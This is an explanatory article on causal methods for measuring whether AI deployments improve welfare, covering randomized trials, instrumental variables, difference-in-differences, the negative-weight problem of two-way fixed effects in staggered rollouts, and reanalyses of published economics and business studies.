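# Measuring the real-world welfare effects of AI deployments with causal study designs

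## What would show that an AI deployment made people better off?

Organizations that deploy an artificial intelligence (AI) system usually want to know whether it helped, for example by making staff more productive, customers happier or patients quicker to recover. Comparing figures from before and after the launch rarely answers this, because so much else changes at the same time. Causal study designs are ways of arranging or choosing a comparison so that the difference between two groups reflects only the system's effect. Economists and medical researchers developed most of these designs to study drugs, schooling and minimum wages, and researchers now apply them to AI. It is harder to determine whether the people involved ended up with higher welfare, meaning better health, more income or time, or lives that go better for them.

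In January 2024 the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba gave some of its customer-service agents a chat assistant built on its Qwen language models. During chats with customers about problems such as refunds or late parcels, the assistant suggested a diagnosis and a solution, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI in Action* that these agents' average customer rating, on a five-point scale, rose from 3.16 in the four weeks before the launch to 3.27 in the four weeks after it. This comparison alone doesn't show how much of the 0.11-point rise the assistant caused.

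But most of the agents had started the job four or five months earlier, and new staff get better with practice. The trial also included the Lunar New Year, which affects what people order and how long deliveries take, so ratings might have risen without the tool. Alibaba could check because it had randomly chosen which agents in a pool of 5,940 got access. Compared with the agents who didn't have the tool, access raised ratings by 0.042 points. The manager's figure is more than twice as large. The two figures weight agents differently, so the difference between them is only a rough guide to what would have happened anyway.

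### Counterfactuals and selection bias

The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same agents in the same weeks without the assistant, which nobody can observe. Statisticians describe this problem using potential outcomes. Each person has a result with the tool, Y(1), and a result without it, Y(0), and the effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), but one of the two results is always missing. *Answering Causal Questions Using Observational Data* (2021), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, concludes that the effect on an individual can't be estimated without strong assumptions, but an average effect over many people sometimes can.

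The obvious comparison is between people who use a tool and people who don't. Suppose users of an assistant finish 12 tasks a day and non-users finish 10. Perhaps the assistant is worth two tasks. Or perhaps the quicker workers were the ones who took it up, and would have finished 11 without it. In that case the gap splits in half:

12 − 10 = (12 − 11) + (11 − 10)

The difference between 12 and 11 is the average effect on the treated (ATT), the mean effect among those who actually used the tool. The difference between 11 and 10 is selection bias, the part of the gap that would exist even if the tool did not. In general notation, with E for an average:

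E[Y | users] − E[Y | non-users] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | users] + (E[Y(0) | users] − E[Y(0) | non-users])

The company's records contain the 12 and the 10, but not the 11. Every study design is a method for estimating that missing number.

The bias can be large. *AI Revolution, Meet the Credibility Revolution*, a post in the newsletter geekway, describes a retailer that gave its software engineers a coding assistant in the second half of 2024. Engineers who used the assistant submitted and completed over 40 percent more pieces of code than engineers who did not, but they had also been well ahead before it arrived. The gain was about 12 percent compared with an estimate of what the same engineers would have done without it. The 12 percent deserves some caution because the newsletter's author co-founded a firm that sells this kind of analysis, and the post doesn't explain how the firm built its estimate.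 The head start doesn't depend on any modelling because it appears in the earlier records.

Selection does not always make a tool look better than it is, so analysts cannot correct for it by reducing every gap between users and non-users. At Alibaba, the agents with lower ratings before the trial tended to use the assistant more, so comparing users with non-users there would tend to make the tool look worse than it was. In the invented example, if the users would have finished only 9 tasks without the assistant, the gap of two tasks would understate an effect of three.

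### What randomization does, and what it leaves open

Randomization removes selection bias because chance, rather than the people involved, decides who gets the tool. Without the tool, the two groups would on average have had the same results, so the untreated group's average can stand in for the average the treated group would have had. The groups need to be reasonably large, because in a trial with a dozen people on each side, luck alone may put more of the better workers in one group.

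Access to software is easy to randomize because an administrator can switch a feature on for one account and off for another. The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, lists three things an organization can randomize: who gets access, when they get it, and who receives encouragement and training to use a tool that is open to everyone.

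None of these is the same as using the tool. In the Alibaba trial, 17.9 percent of the agents with access never sent a suggestion, while 6.2 percent used one in every chat. Dropping the agents who ignored the tool would reintroduce selection bias, because those agents differ from the others. Analysts therefore usually compare everyone who was offered access with everyone who was not, whether or not they used the tool. This comparison estimates the intention-to-treat effect (ITT), the effect of being offered access.

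The effect of use can be calculated by dividing the ITT by the share of workers who become users because they get access. In the invented example, say half the staff would use the assistant if they had it. They finish 11 tasks without it and 12 with it. The other half finish 10 and would ignore it. The employer tosses a coin for each worker to decide who gets access. Workers without access average 10.5 tasks and workers with access average 11, so the ITT is 0.5. A tool that people ignore presumably does nothing for them, so the whole gain came from the half who use it. Dividing 0.5 by one half gives 1 task per user, which matches their increase from 11 to 12.

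That quotient is the local average treatment effect (LATE), the effect of use among people whose use the offer changed. Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens showed in 1994 that it has this meaning even when a tool helps some people and harms others. *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021), the Academy's popular account of the prize they shared that year for their work on such methods, notes that researchers can work out how large this group is but not who belongs to it. In the example, the LATE equals the ATT because nobody without access could use the assistant. If workers without access can open a public chatbot on their phones, some people use AI regardless of the coin toss, and the LATE excludes them.

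At Alibaba, the ITT on ratings was 0.042 points. The LATE, which estimates the effect of going from using suggestions in no chats to using them in all, was 0.184. The ITT is more useful to a firm deciding whether to buy licences, because the firm cannot make people use what it buys. But the ITT can understate harm. If a tool gives dangerous advice and a tenth of the staff follow it, the ITT is only a tenth of the harm among those who do. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences warns that unsafe treatments can look safe for this reason.

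### Instruments and differences in differences

The coin is an instrument, meaning that it shifts adoption and affects the outcome in no other way. That last condition can fail if workers with access also attend a day's training on how to handle angry customers, because the training may raise their ratings and the division would include that gain in the assistant's estimated effect. Ni and colleagues checked for such effects among agents who had access but never used it, and found no significant change in their results. The offer must also not discourage anyone from using the tool, or some people's gains and others' losses can cancel out.

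Researchers can find instruments outside experiments, as Angrist and Alan Krueger did in American school law. Pupils may leave school on reaching a certain age, but everyone born in the same calendar year starts school together, so those with birthdays early in the year can drop out after less schooling. Among men born in the 1930s, those born in the last quarter of the year had 0.15 years more education than those born in the first, and earned about 1.4 percent more. Dividing the difference in earnings by the difference in schooling gives a return of roughly 9 percent for a year of school. This figure applies to people who would leave as soon as the law let them, and is little evidence about those headed for university regardless.

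Often one group gets the tool and another does not, without random assignment or a cutoff such as a birth date to decide who gets it. Difference-in-differences (DiD) compares the change over time in the treated group with the change in the untreated group. Suppose one of two call centres receives an assistant, and its agents go from solving 10 cases a day to 13, while agents in the other centre go from 9 to 11. A before-and-after comparison in the first centre gives an effect of 3, and a comparison of the two centres after the launch gives 2. DiD subtracts the second centre's gain from the first's, which gives 3 − 2 = 1.

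The three answers differ because they rest on different assumptions about the counterfactual, as *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) explains. Treating the before-and-after change as the effect assumes that nothing else would have changed the figure. *Quality in policy impact evaluation*, official British guidance on policy studies, considers this a weak estimate and normally gives it the lowest level of confidence. Comparing the centres only after the launch assumes that their figures would have been the same without the tool. DiD allows the centres to start at different levels and change over time, but assumes that without the tool they would have changed by the same amount. If this assumption, known as parallel trends, holds, DiD recovers the ATT.

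No one can verify parallel trends, because no one can observe how the treated centre would have changed without the tool. The assumption is more believable if the two centres followed similar trends for a year beforehand, but it fails if head office chose a centre that was already improving. The design also requires that people not react before the tool arrives. Agents who hear in March about an assistant due in May may put off difficult cases, which distorts the "before" figure. Estimation is harder when many groups start on different dates than with two groups and two periods. The regression that economists long used can then put negative weights on some of the effects, so that a real gain lowers the estimate.

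### From access to welfare

Even if a study gets all of this right and finds that an assistant raised output on some task, it has not yet shown that anyone was better off. Several steps connect access to welfare, and a gain at one step may not carry through to the next. An organization grants access, some of its staff use the tool, their output on particular tasks changes, the organization's results change, and workers, customers or patients fare better or worse.

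The Center for Global Development, a think tank, convened 30 experts to agree on standard evaluation practices, which it published in April 2026 as the *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook*. According to the experts, technical teams concentrate on product performance and often overlook impact, while impact evaluators may neglect the technology. The playbook has four levels of evaluation. As described in The Agency Fund's *Rethinking AI Evaluation for the Social Sector*, they test whether the model gives the desired responses, whether people interact with the product, whether it supports their thoughts, feelings and actions, and whether access improves human development outcomes. Most evaluation happens at the early levels, and a good result at one level is no evidence about the next.

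People who have access to an AI tool may not use it. The *AI Evidence Playbook* from J-PAL, a research network known for randomized trials of anti-poverty programmes, draws on the history of classroom laptops and improved cookstoves to show that promising tools often go unused. Even when people use an AI tool, their output may not rise if checking a suggestion takes longer than writing the answer themselves.

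When faster work on a task doesn't improve a firm's results, the usual reason is a bottleneck elsewhere in the work. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review of the evidence up to March 2026, the economist Alex Imas gives the example of a developer who writes code twice as fast but still has to attend meetings and wait for colleagues to review the work. If writing code took ten hours of a forty-hour week, doubling the speed frees five hours, an eighth of the week. If the reviewers were already the slowest part of the process, the firm may not ship any more software. Imas adds that study participants often get instructions and training that ordinary employees don't. The review also covers a 2026 survey by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. About 70 percent of the firms were using AI, but more than 80 percent reported no effect on employment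 or productivity over the previous three years. Executives' impressions are a crude measure, but the pattern is what one would expect if gains on single tasks often failed to improve a firm's overall results.

Studies most often skip the last step. A company that handles chats faster can cut prices, raise pay, employ fewer agents or keep the profit, and its productivity figure is the same in every case. Alibaba's customers gave higher ratings, but the assistant made no detectable difference to how many of them came back with the same problem within three days. Customers benefit from a more pleasant chat, but presumably less than from having their problem solved. In a hospital, software that finds more tumours helps patients only if earlier treatment changes the course of the disease. Not all of these benefits can be measured in money, and even for those that can, revenue leaves out consumer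 surplus, which is what a good is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it.

Other people may also lose what the users gain. If a shop uses AI to write better advertisements and draws customers from the shop next door, the neighbour's loss is a spillover, an effect of one unit's treatment on the outcomes of others. A study that used the neighbour as its comparison group would count the same customers twice, as the first shop's gain and as the second shop's decline. The standard definitions of the ITT and the LATE assume that there are no spillovers.

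### Three rival explanations

A measured improvement can have causes other than the AI tool. The most familiar is selection, which can happen among firms and teams as well as individual workers. Firms with good managers may adopt early. Managers may try a new system on their best team, or on a struggling team that would have recovered anyway. Selection can bias even a randomized trial if people leave one group faster than the other.

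A Hawthorne effect is a change in behaviour caused by being observed or studied. Agents who know that head office is watching the results of a pilot may work harder while it lasts. Random assignment does not remove the problem if the agents with the new tool feel more closely watched than those without it. Drug trials use placebos to address a related problem, so that neither patient nor doctor knows who received the drug. Agents can't be kept unaware in the same way, because they can see whether the suggestion box is on the screen.

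A reporting effect changes what people say or record without changing the underlying outcome. Employees may say in a survey that an assistant saves them time because they know their manager paid for it. An assistant that fills in case notes may increase the number of cases marked as solved while just as many customers are still waiting for their money. Randomization doesn't remove this bias, because the assistant changes reporting only in the treated group.

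## Why can a staggered rollout give the wrong answer?

Firms seldom give everyone an AI tool on the same day. One team may get it in March, another in May and the last in September, because licences cost money and staff need training. Economists call this staggered adoption. Evaluators can use the teams still waiting to estimate what would have happened without the tool. But the regression that most researchers used for such data can show a loss from a tool that helped every team in every month, even if teams weren't chosen for their promise, nobody worked harder because they were being watched, and parallel trends holds exactly.

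### What the standard regression compares

When all the treated teams start on one date, DiD needs only four averages, one before and one after for each group. With several start dates there is no single "before" for the teams still waiting, so researchers usually fitted a two-way fixed effects (TWFE) regression:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + βDᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here Yᵢₜ is the outcome for team i in period t, such as the number of cases it closes in a week. The intercept αᵢ accounts for fixed differences between team i and the other teams, and λₜ accounts for anything that affects all teams equally in period t, such as a holiday rush. Dᵢₜ equals 1 once the team has the tool and 0 before that, and εᵢₜ is the remaining variation. The analyst reports a single number, the coefficient β, as the tool's effect.

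With two teams, two periods and one launch, β equals the DiD subtraction exactly. Researchers long assumed that β kept this meaning in larger rollouts, and they relied on it heavily. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2021) reviewed the 20 most cited papers from each year of the *American Economic Review* between 2015 and 2019, and found that 26 of the 100 used a TWFE regression.

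*Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing* (Goodman-Bacon, 2018) proved that when start dates differ, β is a weighted average of every two-group, two-period DiD that the data allow. In each of these comparisons, one group gets the tool while the control group's status stays the same. The problem is that a group that already has the tool can serve as the control. With three start dates and one group that never gets the tool, there are nine comparisons, and in three of them the control group is already using the tool. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, 2023) calls these forbidden comparisons.

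### Two teams and three periods

The smallest possible rollout is enough to show the damage. Team E gets an assistant early, in period 2, and team L gets it late, in period 3. The teams are the same size, and without the assistant each would close 100 cases a week throughout. The assistant raises E's output by 2% in period 2 and by 10% in period 3, and raises L's output by 2% in period 3. The company's records then look like this:

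| Cases closed per week | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team E | 100 | 102 | 110 |
| Team L | 100 | 100 | 102 |

The average effect on the treated (ATT) is the mean of 2%, 10% and 2%, or about 4.7%.

These records allow two small comparisons. From period 1 to period 2, E gets the assistant while L is still waiting:

(102 − 100) − (100 − 100) = 2

From period 2 to period 3, L gets the assistant and E, which already has it, serves as the control:

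(102 − 100) − (110 − 102) = 2 − 8 = −6

L did improve, by 2 cases. But E improved by 8 in the same period because its staff were getting more out of the assistant. The calculation subtracts those 8 cases as if they were a general trend that L would have shared.

TWFE gives the two comparisons equal weight. In Goodman-Bacon's formula, the first one's share depends on how much of the time each team has the tool, which is two thirds for E and one third for L:

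(1 − 2/3) / (1 − (2/3 − 1/3)) = 1/2

So β = (2 − 6)/2 = −2. The regression gives an estimated loss of 2%, even though the assistant's effect was always positive. More data of the same kind wouldn't change the estimate, because the example has no random noise.

Writing E2, E3 and L3 for the three effects shows where the minus sign comes from. The first comparison equals E2. The second equals L3 − (E3 − E2). Their average is

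β = E2 − ½E3 + ½L3 = 2 − 5 + 1 = −2

E's effect in period 3 has a weight of minus one half, so β falls as the assistant's benefit to experienced users grows. If that effect had been 20%, β would have been −7.

### Where the negative weights fall

De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2020), in *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects*, derived the weights for any number of groups and periods. Their method starts by predicting who has the tool from the team and period intercepts alone. When the groups keep the same relative sizes over time, the part of Dᵢₜ left unexplained is

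Dᵢₜ − (team i's average) − (period t's average) + (overall average)

For E in period 2, this is 1 − 2/3 − 1/2 + 1/2 = 1/3. For L in period 3, it is 1 − 1/3 − 1 + 1/2 = 1/6. For E in period 3, it is 1 − 2/3 − 1 + 1/2 = −1/6, which is negative because the prediction for that cell is 7/6, which is more than full treatment (1). Dividing each figure by their sum, 1/3, gives the weights 1, 1/2 and −1/2.

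Negative weights therefore tend to fall on the later results of the teams that got the tool first, in periods when most teams have it. These are often the results management most wants to know about.

The weights depend only on who gets the tool when, so a firm can calculate them from the rollout calendar before anyone has used the software. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille also offer a check to run after estimating β. Scale the weights so that they average 1, then divide the absolute value of β by their standard deviation. The result is the smallest standard deviation of the true effects at which their average could be zero. In the two-team example, it is about 1.1 percentage points. The effect of a new tool could easily vary by more than that, so an analyst who got −2% from these records should not trust even the sign of the estimate.

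This problem doesn't arise if each team's effect stays the same over time. If E had gained 10% in both periods and L 2%, the regression would have given 10 − 5 + 1 = 6%, halfway between the two teams' effects. The ATT would be higher, at 7.3%, because E had the assistant for twice as long, but 6% is still a sensible average.

Kung, Martin and Lok (2026) found the same problem in real data. In *Regression Not-to-the-Mean*, they studied overdose deaths in American states after the media first reported that someone there faced homicide charges for supplying a fatal drug. A model with one constant effect gave a risk ratio of 0.977, which is about 2% fewer deaths and statistically indistinguishable from no change. When they let the effect vary with the time since the first report, the ratios averaged 0.728, or 27% fewer deaths. The negative weights tended to fall on the states with early prosecutions,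 as the theory predicts. Both models used the same records, but a legislator would draw very different conclusions from the two results. Whether prosecutions actually prevent deaths is a separate, disputed question.

### Why AI tools are likely to cause this problem

Abraham and Sun (2018), in *Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, expect effects to change over time when people learn from a treatment and adapt to it, as when they move to a new employer. An AI assistant seems at least as good an example, because staff learn which requests it handles well and which answers need checking, and managers may reorganize the work around it. The gain would then grow with experience, as it does for team E.

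Upgrades differ from learning because they reach every user on the same date. Suppose nobody learns, but the supplier replaces the model in period 3, which raises the assistant's effect from 2% to 6%. E closes 100, 102 and 106 cases, and L closes 100, 100 and 106. The first comparison still gives 2, and the second gives (106 − 100) − (106 − 102), which is also 2. TWFE therefore gives 2%, the effect of the old model, although the mean effect is again 4.7%. The upgrade adds 4 cases to both teams in the same period, so TWFE absorbs it into λ₃, as it would a busy season.

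Gains are likely to grow over time, but they may shrink if enthusiasm for a new tool wears off, and the regression then overstates the effect instead of understating it. If E had gained 10% at first and only 2% in period 3, while L gained 10% on getting the assistant, the regression would have estimated the gain at 10 − 1 + 5 = 14%, more than any team ever gained. Borusyak and colleagues found an overstatement of this kind in earlier research on American tax rebates. Households did most of their extra spending within a month of receiving the money, and a conventional regression that lumped the later weeks together put negative weights on some of the longer-run effects. The corrected estimates of extra spending were about half as large as the standard ones.

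### What a valid comparison can recover

The obvious fix is to drop the second comparison and keep the first. This correctly estimates the effect on E in period 2 as 2%, but it gives no estimate for period 3.

By period 3 both teams have the assistant, so the records don't show how many cases an untreated team would have closed. E closed 110 cases and L closed 102. Those figures fit effects of 10% and 2% with no general change in conditions. They fit equally well with effects of 8% and 0% if better conditions added 2 cases for each team, or with effects of 13% and 5% if worse conditions removed 3. All three accounts satisfy parallel trends. We can tell from the records that E gained 8 points more than L from the assistant in period 3, but we can't tell how much either team gained.

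The valid estimate, 2%, is well below the true mean of 4.7%. It is unbiased, but it covers only the first period of use, before E's staff had learned to use the assistant well. Borusyak and colleagues prove more generally that if every unit eventually gets the treatment, the effects can be followed for no longer than the gap between the first and last start dates. A company whose first team starts in January and whose last starts in June can estimate the effects from January to May, but no statistical method can estimate later effects without further assumptions. The textbook chapter *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) therefore advises analysts to discard the periods in which no untreated group remains.

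A third team that never gets the assistant would solve the problem. This hold-out group would close 100 cases in every period, which would show that conditions didn't change in period 3. Comparing each of the other teams with it would give the correct effects, 10% for E and 2% for L, and therefore the correct mean of 4.7%.

Adding the hold-out group does not fix TWFE. With three teams of equal size, the weight on E's effect in period 3 rises from minus one half to zero, and the other two effects get one half each. The regression then gives 2%, which has the right sign but leaves out the largest gain in the data. A larger hold-out group would give that gain some weight. Randomizing the rollout order doesn't fix the two-team case either. If gains grow with experience, TWFE gives −2% whichever team goes first.

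### Event studies and effects from other dates

Researchers who suspected that effects change over time often replaced the single indicator Dᵢₜ with indicators for each month relative to the launch, such as two months before, the month of the launch, and one month after. Economists call this an event study. The coefficients for the months after launch are supposed to show how the effect develops. If the coefficients for the months before launch are close to zero, researchers take this as a sign that parallel trends is plausible.

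In the original two-team example, a version with indicators for the first and second period of use gives the right answers, 2% and 10%. It doesn't need an untreated team in period 3 because it assumes that the first period of use has the same effect on both teams. E gained 2% in its first period, so L's 2-case rise in period 3 must be entirely due to the assistant. That means there was no general change, so E's 110 cases must reflect a 10% effect. *So You've Been Told to Do My Difference-in-Differences Thing* (Goodman-Bacon, 2019), a plain-language guide, recommends event studies for this reason, but warns that they can fail when the effects develop differently in groups that started at different times.

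An upgrade is enough to make them develop differently. Suppose that L starts in period 3 with a better model than E had at the beginning, and gains 6% at once, while E's effects remain 2% and 10%. L now closes 106 cases in period 3. The regression still allows only 2% for a first period of use, so the other 4 cases go into λ₃, as if every team had improved by 4. Taking those 4 cases off E's gain of 10 leaves 6. In terms of the effects, the estimate for the second period of use is

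E3 + (E2 − L3) = 10 + (2 − 6) = 6

The first term is what the analyst wanted to estimate. The bracket contains effects from the first period of use, which should not be part of an estimate for the second period.

Abraham and Sun showed that this contamination is general. Each event-study coefficient is a weighted sum of the effects at its own relative date, plus weighted sums of the effects at other relative dates. The weights on each of those other dates add up to zero, like the +1 and −1 in the bracket above, so the extra terms cancel if every cohort (a set of units with the same start date) has the same path of effects, but generally not if the paths differ.

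Effects that end up in the period intercepts also distort the pre-launch figures for teams still waiting, so a trend can appear where none exists, or a real one can vanish. An analyst may then reject a sound design or accept a bad one. When Abraham and Sun studied 2,813 patients in a survey of older Americans, the conventional regression suggested that a hospital stay lowered people's medical spending and raised their earnings. Their corrected method reversed both signs, as common sense would suggest.

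### Four repairs

Since 2018 econometricians have proposed several replacements for TWFE. The four best known all estimate the counterfactual without data from teams already using the tool. They differ in which untreated observations they use and how much data they discard. All four still require parallel trends, which can fail when firms choose their own adoption dates.

**Group-time averages.** Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna proposed this method in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2018). The analyst first sorts the teams into cohorts by start date and then estimates a separate effect for each cohort in each period. For the cohort that starts in period g, the effect in a later period t is

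ATT(g,t) = (cohort's average in t − its average in g − 1) − (controls' average in t − their average in g − 1)

Finally, the analyst averages these effects using openly chosen weights, for example in proportion to the number of teams in each cohort. The analyst can also give more weight to control teams that resemble the cohort they are compared with, such as those with equally experienced staff.

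The controls can be teams that never get the tool, or all teams that haven't got it by period t. The wider pool gives more precise estimates, but *Distributional Difference-in-Differences Models with Multiple Time Periods* (2024) warns that units due for treatment later may already be changing their behaviour, in which case never-treated units are the safer choice. The main loss of precision comes from measuring every effect for a cohort against its last period before launch. An unusual month at that point affects all of the cohort's estimates, and earlier months go unused.

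Abraham and Sun's interaction-weighted method keeps the event-study regression but gives each cohort its own set of indicators, so that the March teams and the May teams can follow different paths. The analyst then averages the cohort estimates for a given time since launch, say three months, weighting each cohort by its share of the teams observed at that point. This removes the contamination because the cohorts no longer have to share one path.

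The controls are the teams that never get the tool. If every team eventually gets it, the controls are the last cohort to start, using only data from before it starts. A team that starts in the middle of the rollout therefore never serves as a control, even while it is waiting. *A Generalized Difference-in-Differences Estimator for Randomized Stepped-Wedge and Observational Staggered Adoption Settings* (2024) points out that this leaves fewer usable comparisons than Callaway and Sant'Anna's method. If the hold-out group or the last cohort is small, the estimates will be noisy.

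The imputation method from Borusyak and colleagues fits the team and period intercepts using only the observations without the tool. It adds the two intercepts to predict what each treated team would have done without the tool in each period, then subtracts the prediction from what the team did. The analyst can average these differences in any way. In the two-team example, E's intercept comes from period 1 and the change between periods 1 and 2 comes from L, so the prediction for E in period 2 is 100 and the effect is 2. Period 3 has no observations without the tool, so the method gives no estimate for it, whereas TWFE would have given a misleading one.

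Imputation uses every untreated observation, including all the months before launch and all the teams still waiting. Borusyak and colleagues prove that no other linear unbiased estimator is more precise when the random errors are equally large and unrelated to one another. But the extra months help only if parallel trends held then too. If the teams were drifting apart two years before launch but had stopped by the final months before it, Callaway and Sant'Anna's method could leave out the early drift, while the drift would affect imputation's estimate of the counterfactual.

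**Stacking** turns a staggered rollout into a series of ordinary DiD studies. The analyst picks a window, say from one month before launch to three months after, and builds a separate dataset for each start date. The dataset for the March cohort runs from February to June and contains the March teams and the teams that still don't have the tool at the end of June. The analyst then stacks the datasets and runs a single regression, with separate team and period intercepts for each dataset.

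*Covariate-Balanced Weighted Stacked Difference-in-Differences* (2026) explains that stacking requires the same controls for the whole window. A team that starts in May would be a valid control in March and April, and Callaway and Sant'Anna's method can use it for those months, but stacking leaves it out. Stacking also drops any cohort without a full window or without controls, which always includes the last cohort if there is no hold-out group. A longer window shows more of the learning curve but leaves fewer teams to compare. *Stacked Triple Differences* (Hsieh, 2026), which extends the method to designs with a third comparison, describes stacking as giving up efficiency for transparency. A manager can look at each dataset and see which teams are being compared.

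How much the repairs reduce precision depends on the data. In the tax-rebate study, the confidence intervals were about 50% longer than with imputation when the controls were all the households still waiting, and 2 to 3.5 times as long under Abraham and Sun's narrower rule. Hull (2026) re-estimated many published results in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences* and found that standard errors averaged 9% larger than TWFE's with imputation and 40% larger with a method like Callaway and Sant'Anna's. Since precision improves with the square root of the sample size, offsetting the 40% increase would take roughly twice as many teams, and offsetting the 9% increase about a fifth more. Part of TWFE's advantage comes from the forbidden comparisons, which contain real information when a tool's effect stays constant.

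## How often does the choice of estimator change a published result?

The two-team rollout was an extreme case because it had no hold-out group and the early team's gain grew fivefold in one period. Finding out how often real studies go wrong in the same way requires collecting many staggered rollouts, getting the original data and code to run, and re-estimating every result with a newer method. AI agents can now do most of this work, which is slow by hand. In late 2026 two researchers published such counts, one for economics and one for business research.

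### Economics

Hull began with 16,094 records from ten general-interest economics journals. AI agents read the articles, picked out the staggered rollouts, matched each printed result to its data and code, and ran and debugged the code. Hull set the rules, fetched files the agents couldn't reach and spot-checked their records. This produced 1,430 specifications from 116 papers. A specification is a single reported regression with its own outcome and sample, so one paper can contribute dozens. To keep the comparison simple, Hull left out regressions that control for characteristics that change over time, such as a region's unemployment rate.

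Hull then compared TWFE with two of its replacements, group-time averages and imputation, excluding estimates that depended on very few clusters, such as a handful of states. The TWFE estimates correlated at 0.89 with group-time averages and 0.93 with imputation. The sign changed in 14.9% of comparisons with group-time averages and 12.0% of those with imputation.

Many of these sign changes mean little. If the TWFE estimate is 0.1 and the imputation estimate is −0.1, each with a margin of error of 0.5, the results are compatible despite their opposite signs. When Hull counted only the sign changes in which the two estimates also differed significantly, the shares fell to about 4% and 3%.

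Hull also fitted a hierarchical model to separate noise from real disagreement. The model treats each estimate as an underlying value (what the method would return with unlimited data) plus a random error. The standard errors give the typical size of these errors, and re-estimating each pair on randomly reweighted data shows how closely the two errors move together. Hull then estimated the spread of underlying values that best fits all the pairs when these errors are added.

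The underlying values are closely related, with correlations of 0.91 for group-time averages and 0.97 for imputation. Hull estimates that TWFE gives a statistically significant result with the wrong sign in 2.4% of cases when group-time averages are the benchmark, and in 0.7% when imputation is. These are shares of all comparisons, so the shares among significant results must be higher. The 0.7% is less secure because it depends more on the main model's assumption that the underlying values follow a bell curve. Without that assumption, the estimate is 1.8% for imputation and still 2.4% for group-time averages.

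One reason for the low rates is that negative weights are usually small. Among regressions that report a single overall effect, the median share of negative weights is 1.4% of the total absolute weight. If a share s of the weight is negative, TWFE can turn a set of gains into a loss only when the negatively weighted gains are, on average, more than (1 − s)/s times as large as the others. The two-team example had weights of 1, ½ and −½, so s was one quarter and the threshold was 3. Team E's later gain of 10% was five times the other two gains, so β was negative. With s at 1.4%, the threshold is about 70, and few treatments have effects that uneven.

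In a typical economics paper, then, a sign change probably has a cause other than negative weights, such as noise or true effects that differ in sign. If a policy helped some regions and hurt others, two averages that weight the regions differently can have opposite signs even though neither has a negative weight.

Sign changes may also be less common in published papers than in everyday practice. With group-time averages, they were 16 percentage points less common in papers from 2021 or later, when the critique was well known, and 18 points less common in papers that reported both TWFE and a newer estimator. Authors who saw the estimators give different results may have revised or dropped the finding. An analyst who runs only one TWFE regression for a company's management would not see such a difference.

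### Business research

In *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, Proserpio (2026) applied the same protocol to *Management Science* and *Marketing Science*. The agents found 88 papers with a suitable staggered rollout, but only 41 had usable data, partly because companies often don't let researchers share their records. Proserpio could re-estimate 355 specifications from 40 papers. The comparisons below come from the 28 or 29 papers whose estimates didn't depend on a few clusters.

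| Compared with TWFE | Hull, group-time averages | Hull, imputation | Proserpio, group-time averages | Proserpio, imputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of estimates | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Estimates that change sign | 14.9% | 12.0% | 25.1% | 18.0% |
| Correlation of underlying values | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Significant TWFE estimate with the wrong sign | 2.4% | 0.7% | 13.4% | 11.9% |
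| Average increase in standard error | 40% | 9% | 61% | 30% |

The methods produce conflicting results much more often in business research, and the newer ones lose more precision there. Negative weights also have a larger share, with a median of 5.4%, which lowers the threshold for a reversal from about 70 to about 18.

Proserpio compares these results with an earlier version of Hull's paper, which covered 1,346 specifications from 108 papers and found sign changes in 14.5% and 10.8% of comparisons. The figures in the later version are slightly higher, so the gap between the fields is a little narrower than Proserpio reports.

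The small number of papers is a bigger concern. Leaving out one paper at a time gives correlations of underlying values for imputation from 0.48 to 0.92, and the top of that range is close to the economics figure. The raw shares of sign changes vary less, staying between 21% and 27% for group-time averages and between 15% and 19% for imputation, whichever paper is left out.

How often estimators disagree in business research also depends on which regressions are included. Proserpio separately re-estimated business papers that the protocol had excluded because their controls change over time. In 100 such comparisons, imputation and TWFE had a correlation of 0.99 and opposite signs only 3% of the time. Group-time averages still changed the sign in 29% of cases, partly because that method used the controls' early values while the other two used their current ones, a difference unrelated to negative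 weights.

### Which rollouts are most at risk

Most of the disagreement in Proserpio's sample comes from unbalanced panels, in which people, shops or firms enter and leave during the study. These panels account for about 85% of the comparisons. In them, two-way fixed effects (TWFE) estimates have a correlation of 0.47 with group-time average estimates and 0.55 with imputation estimates. In the other data, the correlations are 0.92 and 0.99.

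Turnover can make the methods give different estimates even if a tool has no effect. Suppose a team has one agent who closes 8 cases a day and one who closes 12, and the slower agent quits just as an AI assistant arrives. The team's average rises from 10 to 12. Group-time averages, as both researchers computed them, use whoever is present in each period and would show a gain of 2. TWFE and imputation compare each agent with the same agent's earlier record and would show no gain. Software also differs in how it handles turnover. One common program for group-time averages drops everyone who is missing in any period, while another keeps people who appear in both of the periods being compared. In one of Proserpio's panels, switching from averages of everyone present to this second rule reversed the sign of the estimate.

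Turnover can't be the whole explanation, because imputation also agrees less with TWFE in these panels, and the correlations in Hull's unbalanced panels were still around 0.9. Part of the problem may be that many of the business rollouts eventually reached everyone. Where no unit stayed untreated, the TWFE and imputation estimates were essentially uncorrelated (−0.05). That figure comes from only five papers, but it fits the theory. The economics data are also consistent with it, since each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of never-treated units was associated with a rate of sign changes under imputation that was 2 percentage points lower.

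Units that were already treated when the data begin also cause problems. They have no "before" period, so the treatment's effect on them can't be estimated, but TWFE still uses them as controls for other units. In Hull's sample, a 10 percentage point higher share of these always-treated units was associated with a 7.3 percentage point higher rate of sign changes under group-time averages. Proserpio's sample is too small to confirm this.

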